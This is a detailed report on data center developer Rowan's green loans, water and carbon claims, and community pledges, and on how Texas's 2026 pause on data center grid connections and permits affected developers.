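Sustainalytics, a research firm owned by Morningstar, had rated Rowan's framework "Strong" by September 2025. Its opinions assess how much the planned spending would contribute to sustainability and whether the framework's rules follow the industry's principles, as in *Encevo Group Green Finance Program Framework* (Sustainalytics, 2025). Rowan's "Strong" is presumably a grade for the expected contribution to sustainability, as it was for Intersect, an energy developer (Sustainalytics, 2025).

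For Intersect, Sustainalytics averaged the grades of three spending categories, weighting them equally. This can inflate the score of a company that spends nearly everything in one category. For example, a framework that scores 5 out of 5 for renewable energy, 5 for water and 3 for data center buildings would average 4.3. If the company spent 98 percent of the money on buildings and 1 percent on each of the others, the average weighted by spending would be 3.04.

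The rating also can't show whether a particular campus follows the framework's rules. Sustainalytics calls its opinion "point-in-time" and considers information that the borrower supplies. Rowan had its rating before it closed the loans for Cinco and Temple. A separate review can check individual projects, as Sustainalytics' *STACK Infrastructure Pre-Issuance Letter (2025)* (2025) did for another developer, but Rowan's announcements cite only the framework's rating.

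### If a borrower breaks the rules

A green loan normally carries no penalty for high emissions, unlike a sustainability-linked loan, whose interest rate rises if the borrower misses an agreed target. A borrower that misspends a green loan, or fails to report on it, usually has to stop calling it green. The contract could treat either failure as a default, but lenders commonly agree that it won't. Rowan's announcements mention no penalty for high emissions, misspending or failing to report.

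Losing the label would probably cost Rowan little in interest. A hypothetical but plausible discount of 0.05 percentage points on Temple's $2.9 billion loan would save about $1.5 million a year, compared with total interest of about $200 million a year at 7 percent. Rowan would have more to fear from embarrassment and from losing banks that have their own green lending targets.

### The three green loans

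The first loan under the framework was $925 million for Bauxite's third phase. A $2.9 billion loan for Temple followed in May 2026, when Rowan gave the total as $4.4 billion across three projects. The third project is almost certainly Cinco, because its $551 million loan brings the total to $4.38 billion. Counting the $300 million corporate facility instead would bring it to only $4.13 billion.

Bauxite's first two loans came before the framework. Rowan's most detailed environmental claims are about Bauxite I, a campus it built without a green loan.

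Rowan has not confirmed that November's $1.5 billion financing is green, and it probably isn't. Rowan used the word in its headline for Temple but not in the one for this financing. In September 2025 it also listed its corporate facility separately from the green Bauxite loan, without calling the facility green. A corporate loan can be labeled green, but Rowan would have to promise to spend the money only on qualifying projects before knowing which of its sites would go ahead.

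### Embodied carbon at Bauxite I

Embodied carbon is the emissions from making a building's materials and constructing it. Rowan's *New Case Study* reports a 23 percent reduction in embodied carbon at Bauxite I but doesn't identify the baseline. The usual baseline is a hypothetical building of the same size made with conventional concrete and steel. The reported reduction depends heavily on which hypothetical building is chosen, because one with higher emissions makes the reduction larger.

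Rowan guided its early design decisions with life-cycle assessment, which adds up emissions from quarrying and manufacturing onward. The announcement doesn't name an independent verifier for the 23 percent figure. It says Rowan is "targeting" an Excellent rating from BREEAM, a British certification scheme for buildings, so Rowan had not yet received that certificate.

Such assessments often cover only the structure and outer walls. They may leave out generators and transformers, and they normally leave out the tenant's computers, which the tenant replaces every few years.

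By a rough calculation, the 23 percent cut in embodied carbon would equal less than two weeks of emissions from the campus's electricity. Rowan planned about 800,000 square feet for the first phase. If a conventional building of that size caused 75,000 metric tons of emissions, the cut would save about 17,000 tons. At 70 percent of its 231 MW, the campus would use 1.4 million megawatt-hours a year. That would cause about 500,000 tons of emissions at 0.35 tons per megawatt-hour, roughly the average for the regional grid. If the building's embodied carbon were four times as high, the saving would still equal less than two months of emissions from electricity.

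The reduction is still worthwhile. Energy Connects' *The Data Center Surge Has a Hidden Source of Carbon Emissions* makes the same comparison between operations and construction, but notes that an operator can switch to cleaner electricity later, while greener materials are the only way to reduce embodied emissions. Rowan also has more control over concrete than over the tenant's power contracts.

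Rowan projects energy cost savings of 16.68 percent at the same campus, again without stating a baseline. Lowering PUE from 1.5 to 1.25 would cut the electricity bill by almost exactly that much, so the figure is plausible, but 1.5 would be a lenient baseline. Rowan kept 75 percent of construction waste out of landfill, and its *Sustainable Impact* now sets a target of 85 percent.

### The water offset at Cinco

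Cinco draws on the Edwards Aquifer, which supplies drinking water to more than 2.5 million people. According to Rowan's *Local Investment Drives 250% Water Offset at Cinco* (2026), the company and its tenant will donate to a conservation program that helps farmers replace flood irrigation with more efficient equipment, such as center pivots (long sprinkler arms that rotate around a field). The donation is meant to save two and a half times as much water as the data center uses.

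The baseline is Cinco's own water use, but Rowan doesn't give the number of gallons or the size of the donation. Quinbrook says the closed-loop cooling system needs water only at startup. Quinbrook expects the farm projects to be in place by the end of 2026 and to reduce pumping over ten years, starting in 2027.

Rowan's Temple campus also has closed-loop cooling, with a first fill of 1 to 2 million gallons and then a limit of 4,000 gallons a day, according to US 105. If Cinco used the same amounts, it would need at most 16.6 million gallons over ten years, and a 250 percent offset would be 41.5 million gallons, or about 4 million a year. A center pivot typically covers about 125 acres. If switching saved half a foot of water a year across one such field, it would save about 20 million gallons annually, nearly five times the required offset. The percentage is large mainly because the data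 center uses so little water directly.

The aquifer could gain less than that. Some farmers might have bought the equipment anyway, and others might use the water they save to irrigate more land or sell the right to pump it. Some water from flood irrigation also soaks back into the ground, so a reduction in pumping can overstate the real saving. Neither Rowan nor Quinbrook names anyone who will verify the result. The Edwards Aquifer Authority, which regulates pumping, could do it by comparing farms' withdrawals before and after the change.

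The offset also appears to leave out water used to generate electricity. A 300 MW campus running at 70 percent uses 1.84 million megawatt-hours a year. If half of that came from gas plants that evaporate 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, those plants would consume 184 million gallons a year, more than 100 times Temple's annual limit of 1.46 million. Most of that water would come from outside the Edwards Aquifer, so it matters less to Medina County than to the state. But closed-loop cooling generally uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, so it moves part of the water use to power plants.

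Quinbrook's *Sustainability Report 2025* (2026) says Rowan is still developing ways to benchmark its projects' water use. Until then, comparing water use across campuses will be difficult.

### $38 million in Temple

The $38 million figure measures funding and has no environmental baseline. On its home page, Rowan lists the recipients as the South Temple water infrastructure program, the Sammons Community Center, and an aquifer storage and recovery program, but does not give the amount for each. Cities use aquifer storage and recovery to store spare water underground in wet periods and pump it out in dry ones.

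The contribution is far larger than the campus's direct water use would justify. At 300 gallons per home, 4,000 gallons a day would supply about 13 homes. But Rowan's campus is in South Temple, so some of the new pipes may serve it. Developers often have to pay for such pipes anyway, so that part of the contribution would be more a construction cost than a gift. The city can verify that Rowan pays, but showing an environmental benefit would require figures for the water stored or the leaks prevented.

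Lozano Carver (2026), in *Data centers spend $340M to improve reputations in rural Texas*, counted more than $343 million in gifts and investments by data center companies across the state. Rowan's $38 million is about 11 percent of that total. Much of the money went to communities that had fought data centers, which Lozano Carver sees as an apparent attempt to win them over. Suzanne Bellsnyder, who publishes two newspapers in the Texas Panhandle, told her that data centers are an opportunity for rural places with little tax money for infrastructure. Both can be right, because a town can still use infrastructure that a company funded for publicity. In Temple, the money has not ended the opposition, as Williams reported after the council's vote.

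### Where the electricity comes from

Any judgment of the green label should give the most weight to electricity. S&P Global's *No Deal, Big Gaps* lists the emissions from a data center's power, its water use and its energy efficiency as the main factors in the firm's reviews of green debt.

Quinbrook calls Rowan's pipeline "renewable-powered" and puts its contracted capacity at 1,226 MW, most of which is not yet running. Rowan's own wording is more cautious. Its *Sustainability & ESG* promises to support customers' goals for "renewable energy access" but does not commit Rowan to buying renewable energy. A listing by the Frederick Chamber, a local business association, says only that Rowan works "whenever possible" with hyperscalers committed to 100 percent renewable energy.

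Rowan promised more under its earlier name, Rowan Green Data, when, according to Quinbrook, it offered to develop renewable power projects and supply their electricity to data centers. It joined the Corporate Energy Buyers Association in June 2026, but joining does not itself involve buying power.

A hyperscaler usually backs its claim to use renewable power with renewable energy certificates. A wind or solar farm receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates and can sell it separately from the electricity. A company that buys as many certificates in a year as it uses megawatt-hours can claim to run on 100 percent renewable energy, even though its data centers draw the same mix of electricity from the grid as their neighbors.

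A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. If its owner buys certificates from a solar farm that generates 300 MW for eight hours a day, also 2,400 megawatt-hours, annual matching counts 100 percent of the data center's use as matched. Hourly matching compares supply and use in each hour, normally on the same grid. The solar farm covers the 800 megawatt-hours used during those eight hours but none of the other 1,600, so only 33 percent is matched. To reach 100 percent, the owner would need batteries, wind power or some other clean supply at night.

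The extra solar power is still useful if it replaces gas elsewhere during the day. It cuts emissions less on a grid that already has plenty of solar power at noon, and buying certificates from an old wind farm that would have run anyway may not cut them at all. A claim of 100 percent therefore needs to include at least when and on which grid the power was generated, and whether the purchase helped to build anything new.

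If Bauxite I's tenant bought no clean power, the campus's emissions of 500,000 tons a year would nearly equal the 531,000 tons that Quinbrook reported for its whole portfolio in 2025. (A summary page of Quinbrook's report gives 360,000 tons.) Amazon, the tenant, has reported matching all its electricity with renewable energy each year since 2023, so its accounts would leave out most of the campus's emissions. They would probably include many of them if Amazon had to match its electricity use with renewable energy hour by hour.

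### Backup generators and the developer's control

Amazon itself applied for the generator permit at Bauxite I. Before interviewing Daitch and JD Lambert, Rowan's director of sustainable practices, Roberts had questioned which promises a developer can keep when the tenant often makes such decisions, and Amazon's application supports his doubt. Temple may be different because it is a turnkey campus, which means Rowan buys the generators, but a tenant can still specify which ones it wants.

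Diesel backup matters more for local air than for the climate. If Amazon burned all the diesel its permit allows, about 552,000 gallons a year, it would emit roughly 5,600 tons of carbon dioxide, about 1 percent of the estimated emissions from grid electricity. Roberts also discussed "bridge gas" with the two executives, which means running a campus on gas generators until the grid connection is ready. This could emit much more than diesel backup. At 0.45 tons per megawatt-hour, 100 MW of bridge gas running all year would emit almost 400,000 tons.

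Roberts also questioned whether Rowan faces any penalty for breaking its promises, including those in the "community guarantee" it published in September. Rowan argues that its long-term ownership keeps it accountable after a campus opens. Ownership is a reasonable incentive while Rowan keeps the campus, but developers often sell finished buildings to repay construction loans, and a buyer might not feel bound by Rowan's voluntary pledges.

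The limit of 4,000 gallons of water a day at Temple is part of a water service agreement with the city, which can check compliance by reading the meter. The agreement could remain in force if the site changed owners. The 250 percent offset at Cinco is much more ambitious, but Rowan describes it only as an aim.

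## Texas's 2026 pause on data center approvals

Rowan had made its promises about water and noise mainly to towns and lenders. In August 2026 Texas demanded similar information from developers seeking to connect data centers to the state's main grid and withheld key approvals while it checked their answers. By early December the state was issuing environmental permits again, but the largest projects were still waiting for the grid operator's audit.

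### The order of 3 August

In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott wanted Texas to become an "epicenter of AI development". He became more critical in 2026, as local opposition grew and his November reelection vote approached. In June he told the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, the grid operator, to make data centers pay for the electric infrastructure they need. On 3 August, Abbott (2026) ordered both bodies to audit every data center in the connection process "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward", and set no end date for the pause.

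One of Abbott's reasons was a lack of information. The commission had notified 377 companies of a survey on water and power use, and only 28 responded, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). He now wanted each project to disclose its public subsidies, power supply, water use, measures to protect neighbors, and owners.

The same day, ERCOT paused Batch Zero, its study of the first group of large projects, and postponed the final eligibility decisions due on 7 August. It planned to give provisional decisions by the end of the month. It also stopped approving energization, which is when a site first draws power from the grid. ERCOT (2026) set out how the pause applied to projects of different sizes.

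| Project | Effect of the August order |
|---|---|
| Data center already operating | None |
| 75 MW or more, with every other grid step complete | ERCOT withheld approval to energize |
| 75 MW or more, at an earlier stage | ERCOT postponed its final Batch Zero decision |
| 25 MW to just under 75 MW | Could still connect, but had to answer questions |
| Under 25 MW | Outside ERCOT's review |

The pause applied even to projects with signed grid agreements. Seventeen data centers and cryptocurrency mines, with a combined peak demand of 6,608 MW, needed only ERCOT's approval to energize before the end of 2026, and all had to wait. Their owners could keep building because the order covered grid connections, not construction.

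The commission let ERCOT continue some other work on large projects during the audit, according to Pillsbury, a law firm. For example, ERCOT could include provisionally accepted projects in its quarterly check of the grid's stability. Without that exception, six projects expecting power in early 2027 could have missed their dates even if they later passed the audit.

The law firm Gibson Dunn wrote in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that the order was "not a moratorium on data center development", while The Texas Tribune called it one. The order did not stop construction, but for a finished campus waiting for power, it had much the same effect as a moratorium.

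### Senate Bill 6 and the audit

The audit relied partly on rules that Texas had already begun to write. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, sets standards for customers that want to draw 75 MW or more. They must show that they control their site and provide financial security. They must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas, so that ERCOT doesn't plan for the same data center twice. The law also requires the commission to review how customers share the cost of the transmission grid.

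ERCOT checked each Batch Zero project against the rules for its category. Depending on the category, a developer might have to confirm that it had ordered equipment with long delivery times, hired a general contractor and signed a binding contract with the company that would use the power. ERCOT could ask for the purchase orders and contracts, and inspect sites due to energize before April 2027. It would remove a project from Batch Zero if the developer failed verification or did not respond.

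A developer that has already ordered equipment and hired a contractor is more likely to pass, but it also loses the most if the state delays approval.

K&L Gates' *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* (2026), another law firm's note, objected that the state had published no criteria for passing the audit. ERCOT's August presentation largely resolved this for Batch Zero eligibility, but it set no passing standard for water use, noise or tax breaks. Developers had to report on these without knowing how the state would use the information.

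### The September pause on environmental permits

On 21 September, Abbott extended the pause to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which regulates air pollution and stormwater runoff from construction sites. He told it to issue no permits to data center projects until ERCOT and the Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply, had finished their audits, according to *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026). The order could prevent a new campus from breaking ground, but a developer that already had the permits it needed could continue.

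In October, two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, found that some data center construction permits were still going through despite the pause. TCEQ suspended those permits, then shut down its automated filing system and required applications on paper.

On 13 November, Abbott's office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts. TCEQ then resumed its normal permit reviews after a pause of just under eight weeks. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a reprint of a Texas Tribune article, describes the decision and the reaction to it.

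Public Citizen called on TCEQ's commissioners to resign. Kathryn Guerra, who leads its campaign on the agency, objected that TCEQ had resumed approvals without sharing the audit's results with communities or explaining how it would use them. Her criticism is fair, because Abbott had justified the pause by saying that TCEQ needed to consider the audit's information, and ERCOT was not due to report its findings until 10 December.

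### The position in early December

ERCOT plans to file separate reports on Batch Zero eligibility and community impacts on 10 December, and the utility commission will discuss them on 17 December. ERCOT's hold on energizing large data centers was to last until it verified their eligibility. If the hold ends at the December meeting, it will have lasted about four and a half months.

By 5 November ERCOT had received audit responses from 93 percent of 465 projects, whereas only about 7 percent of the companies notified of the earlier survey had responded by June. The two groups are not identical, but developers clearly have more reason to respond when their grid connection depends on it.

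The pause may also continue under a new governor. Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new data center laws. She takes office on 19 January 2027, a week after the legislature convenes for a regular session that can run until the end of May. If ERCOT resumes approvals in December, Hinojosa could seek another pause a month later.

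### What delay costs a developer that has borrowed

During a pause, a developer keeps paying interest, and its deposits and letters of credit remain committed. Equipment that arrives on time may need storage, and its warranty may start before the developer can use the equipment.

Suppose a developer has borrowed $1.5 billion, the size of Rowan's November financing, at 8 percent a year and has spent it all on sites that are on hold. It would owe $120 million a year in interest, or $10 million a month, so a pause from 3 August to 17 December would cost about $45 million. Rowan's own cost would be lower if it had drawn only part of the money or was also using it outside Texas.

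The energy research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost their developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Spread evenly, $15 billion would be about $90 million for a 300 MW campus. Actual costs would vary widely because a developer with a finished building has borrowed far more than one that holds only an option on land.

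Who bears the loss depends on the contracts. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, advised companies and lenders with money in Texas projects to check three kinds of clause:

- A force majeure clause can excuse a party for delays caused by events outside its control.
- A change-in-law clause sets out who pays if new legal requirements raise costs or cause delays.
- A termination clause can let a tenant leave if the building is too late.

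The parties could disagree about whether a governor's letter to regulators counts as a change in law. Even if the developer gets more time from its tenant, it still has to pay its lenders, unless the loan agreement gives it similar relief.

Losing the tenant would usually be worse than a few months of interest. The developer would have to find another tenant while its debt kept growing, and construction lenders might refuse to release more money for a building with no lease. A tenant is more likely to leave if it can find a site with power in another state, because the same pause would delay its alternatives in Texas.

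### Why Rowan welcomed the pause

Rowan's chief executive, Charley Daitch, wrote to Abbott on 7 August, four days after the order. Rowan published the letter and said in the headline that it "strongly supports" the directive. In the letter, Daitch supported Abbott's "efforts to ensure responsible data center growth" and did not mention the halt in approvals or its cost.

He mainly argued that strict standards reserve grid capacity for projects that cover their own costs. Rowan had reason to think it would do well under such standards. It had completed the state's water and power surveys, which few companies had done by June, and it had three leased campuses under construction in Texas.

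The timing also limited the damage to Rowan. Temple was not due to open until late 2027, so a pause ending in December 2026 need not delay it. Cinco was at greater risk of delay because its utility planned to supply the first power in mid-2026. If the campus had not received that power when the order came, it would have had to wait.

Daitch also cited the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Rowan had signed in July. He said Rowan protects Texans by paying for its own grid upgrades and signed the pledge to extend that protection to all Americans. In Texas, the pledge matters less than the financial security rules, because a utility can keep a developer's security but cannot collect money under a voluntary pledge.

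On 12 August, the Office of the Texas Governor (2026) announced that Google, Rowan and the data center company CleanSpark "will comply" with Abbott's standards. A week later, Egan (2026), in *Texas Governor Pauses New Data Centers, Mirroring Growing U.S. Skepticism*, reported that the governor's office had certified Rowan and several other companies as compliant and free to proceed. The announcement had recorded only an intention to comply, and it had repeated that regulators had to audit the projects before they could move forward.

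Rowan may find one of Abbott's standards hard to meet. He wants data centers to stop relying on taxpayer-funded incentives, but Daitch promised only to disclose Rowan's public financial assistance. The following month, Temple approved another tax break for the company.

### Who can enforce Rowan's promises

On 21 September, the day Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, Rowan published its Rowan Community Guarantee. Residents usually have little basis to sue over a company's published promise, because they have no contract with the company. The guarantee would be much stronger if Rowan wrote its terms into agreements with towns or accepted them as conditions of its permits.

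The same problem affects the commitments in Daitch's August letter, though other rules and contracts make some of them enforceable.

| Commitment in the letter | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|
| Pay for all the electrical infrastructure its projects need | The utility, through its connection agreement and financial security |
| Use closed-loop cooling | A city, if its water contract or permit requires this |
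| Pay for upgrades to town water and sewer systems | The city or water provider, if Rowan signs an agreement |
| Limit traffic, noise and light, and keep buildings back from neighbors | Whoever signs the community agreement, or a city through zoning |
| Disclose subsidies and ownership | State regulators, by refusing a grid connection |

Local governments can negotiate community benefits agreements, contracts in which a developer commits to specific benefits or protections. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) analyzes eight signed agreements. To be useful, an agreement needs measurable limits, a named party that can enforce them, and a penalty large enough to matter to a company building a multibillion-dollar campus. It should also bind any later owner.

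Roberts asked Daitch on Volts whether the industry's promises should be written into law. A law would cover developers that make no promises and would still apply after a sale. It could also help Rowan if it already meets the standard, because its competitors would face the same costs.

### Residents, ratepayers and the industry

Many residents wanted the state to go further than Abbott did. Both Republicans and Democrats worried about grid reliability, pollution from new gas generators and water use during droughts. Sam Law, a researcher at FracTracker Alliance, dismissed the pause and its partial end as "political theatre" and called for a true moratorium.

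Local governments had already found it hard to stop construction. Hill County, southwest of Dallas, passed a one-year moratorium in May but rescinded it after a lawsuit, according to E&E News' *Texas governor talks tough on data centers, calls for clampdown*. This strengthens the case for state action, because when a county has little power over construction, its residents have few other ways to slow a project.

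Ratepayer advocates worry mainly that utilities will build power lines and substations for data centers that never open. If the developer's security doesn't cover the cost, other customers may have to pay. An audit that removes doubtful projects before the utility builds anything reduces that risk. But delaying a sound project doesn't protect ratepayers, and it postpones when a large new customer starts helping to pay for the existing grid.

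The industry mostly avoided open opposition. After Abbott's June letter, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, expressed support for responsible growth and said members were already doing much of what Abbott wanted, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. If so, an audit should pose little risk to them, but they could still lose money while waiting for its results. President Trump was more critical, calling the pause a mistake in places where the community wants a data center.

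### Whether a pause helps developers with approvals

Owners of operating data centers are the most likely to benefit. They keep collecting rent while new competitors wait for approval, and they can ask for higher rent when a lease ends if hyperscalers are short of space.

The advantage is weaker for a campus that has permits and a grid agreement but no power yet. A hyperscaler may prefer it to a site with neither, but even the 17 projects waiting only to energize could not open. Lenders may now treat a Texas grid agreement as less certain and charge more for construction loans, even to developers that pass the audit.

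A long pause on new applications could make Rowan's three leased campuses more valuable if ERCOT lets them energize on time. But Daitch also told Abbott that Rowan had a "substantial pipeline of development-ready projects" in Texas. If Hinojosa stops new approvals until the legislature acts, Rowan could be paying interest on money spent on those sites well into 2027.
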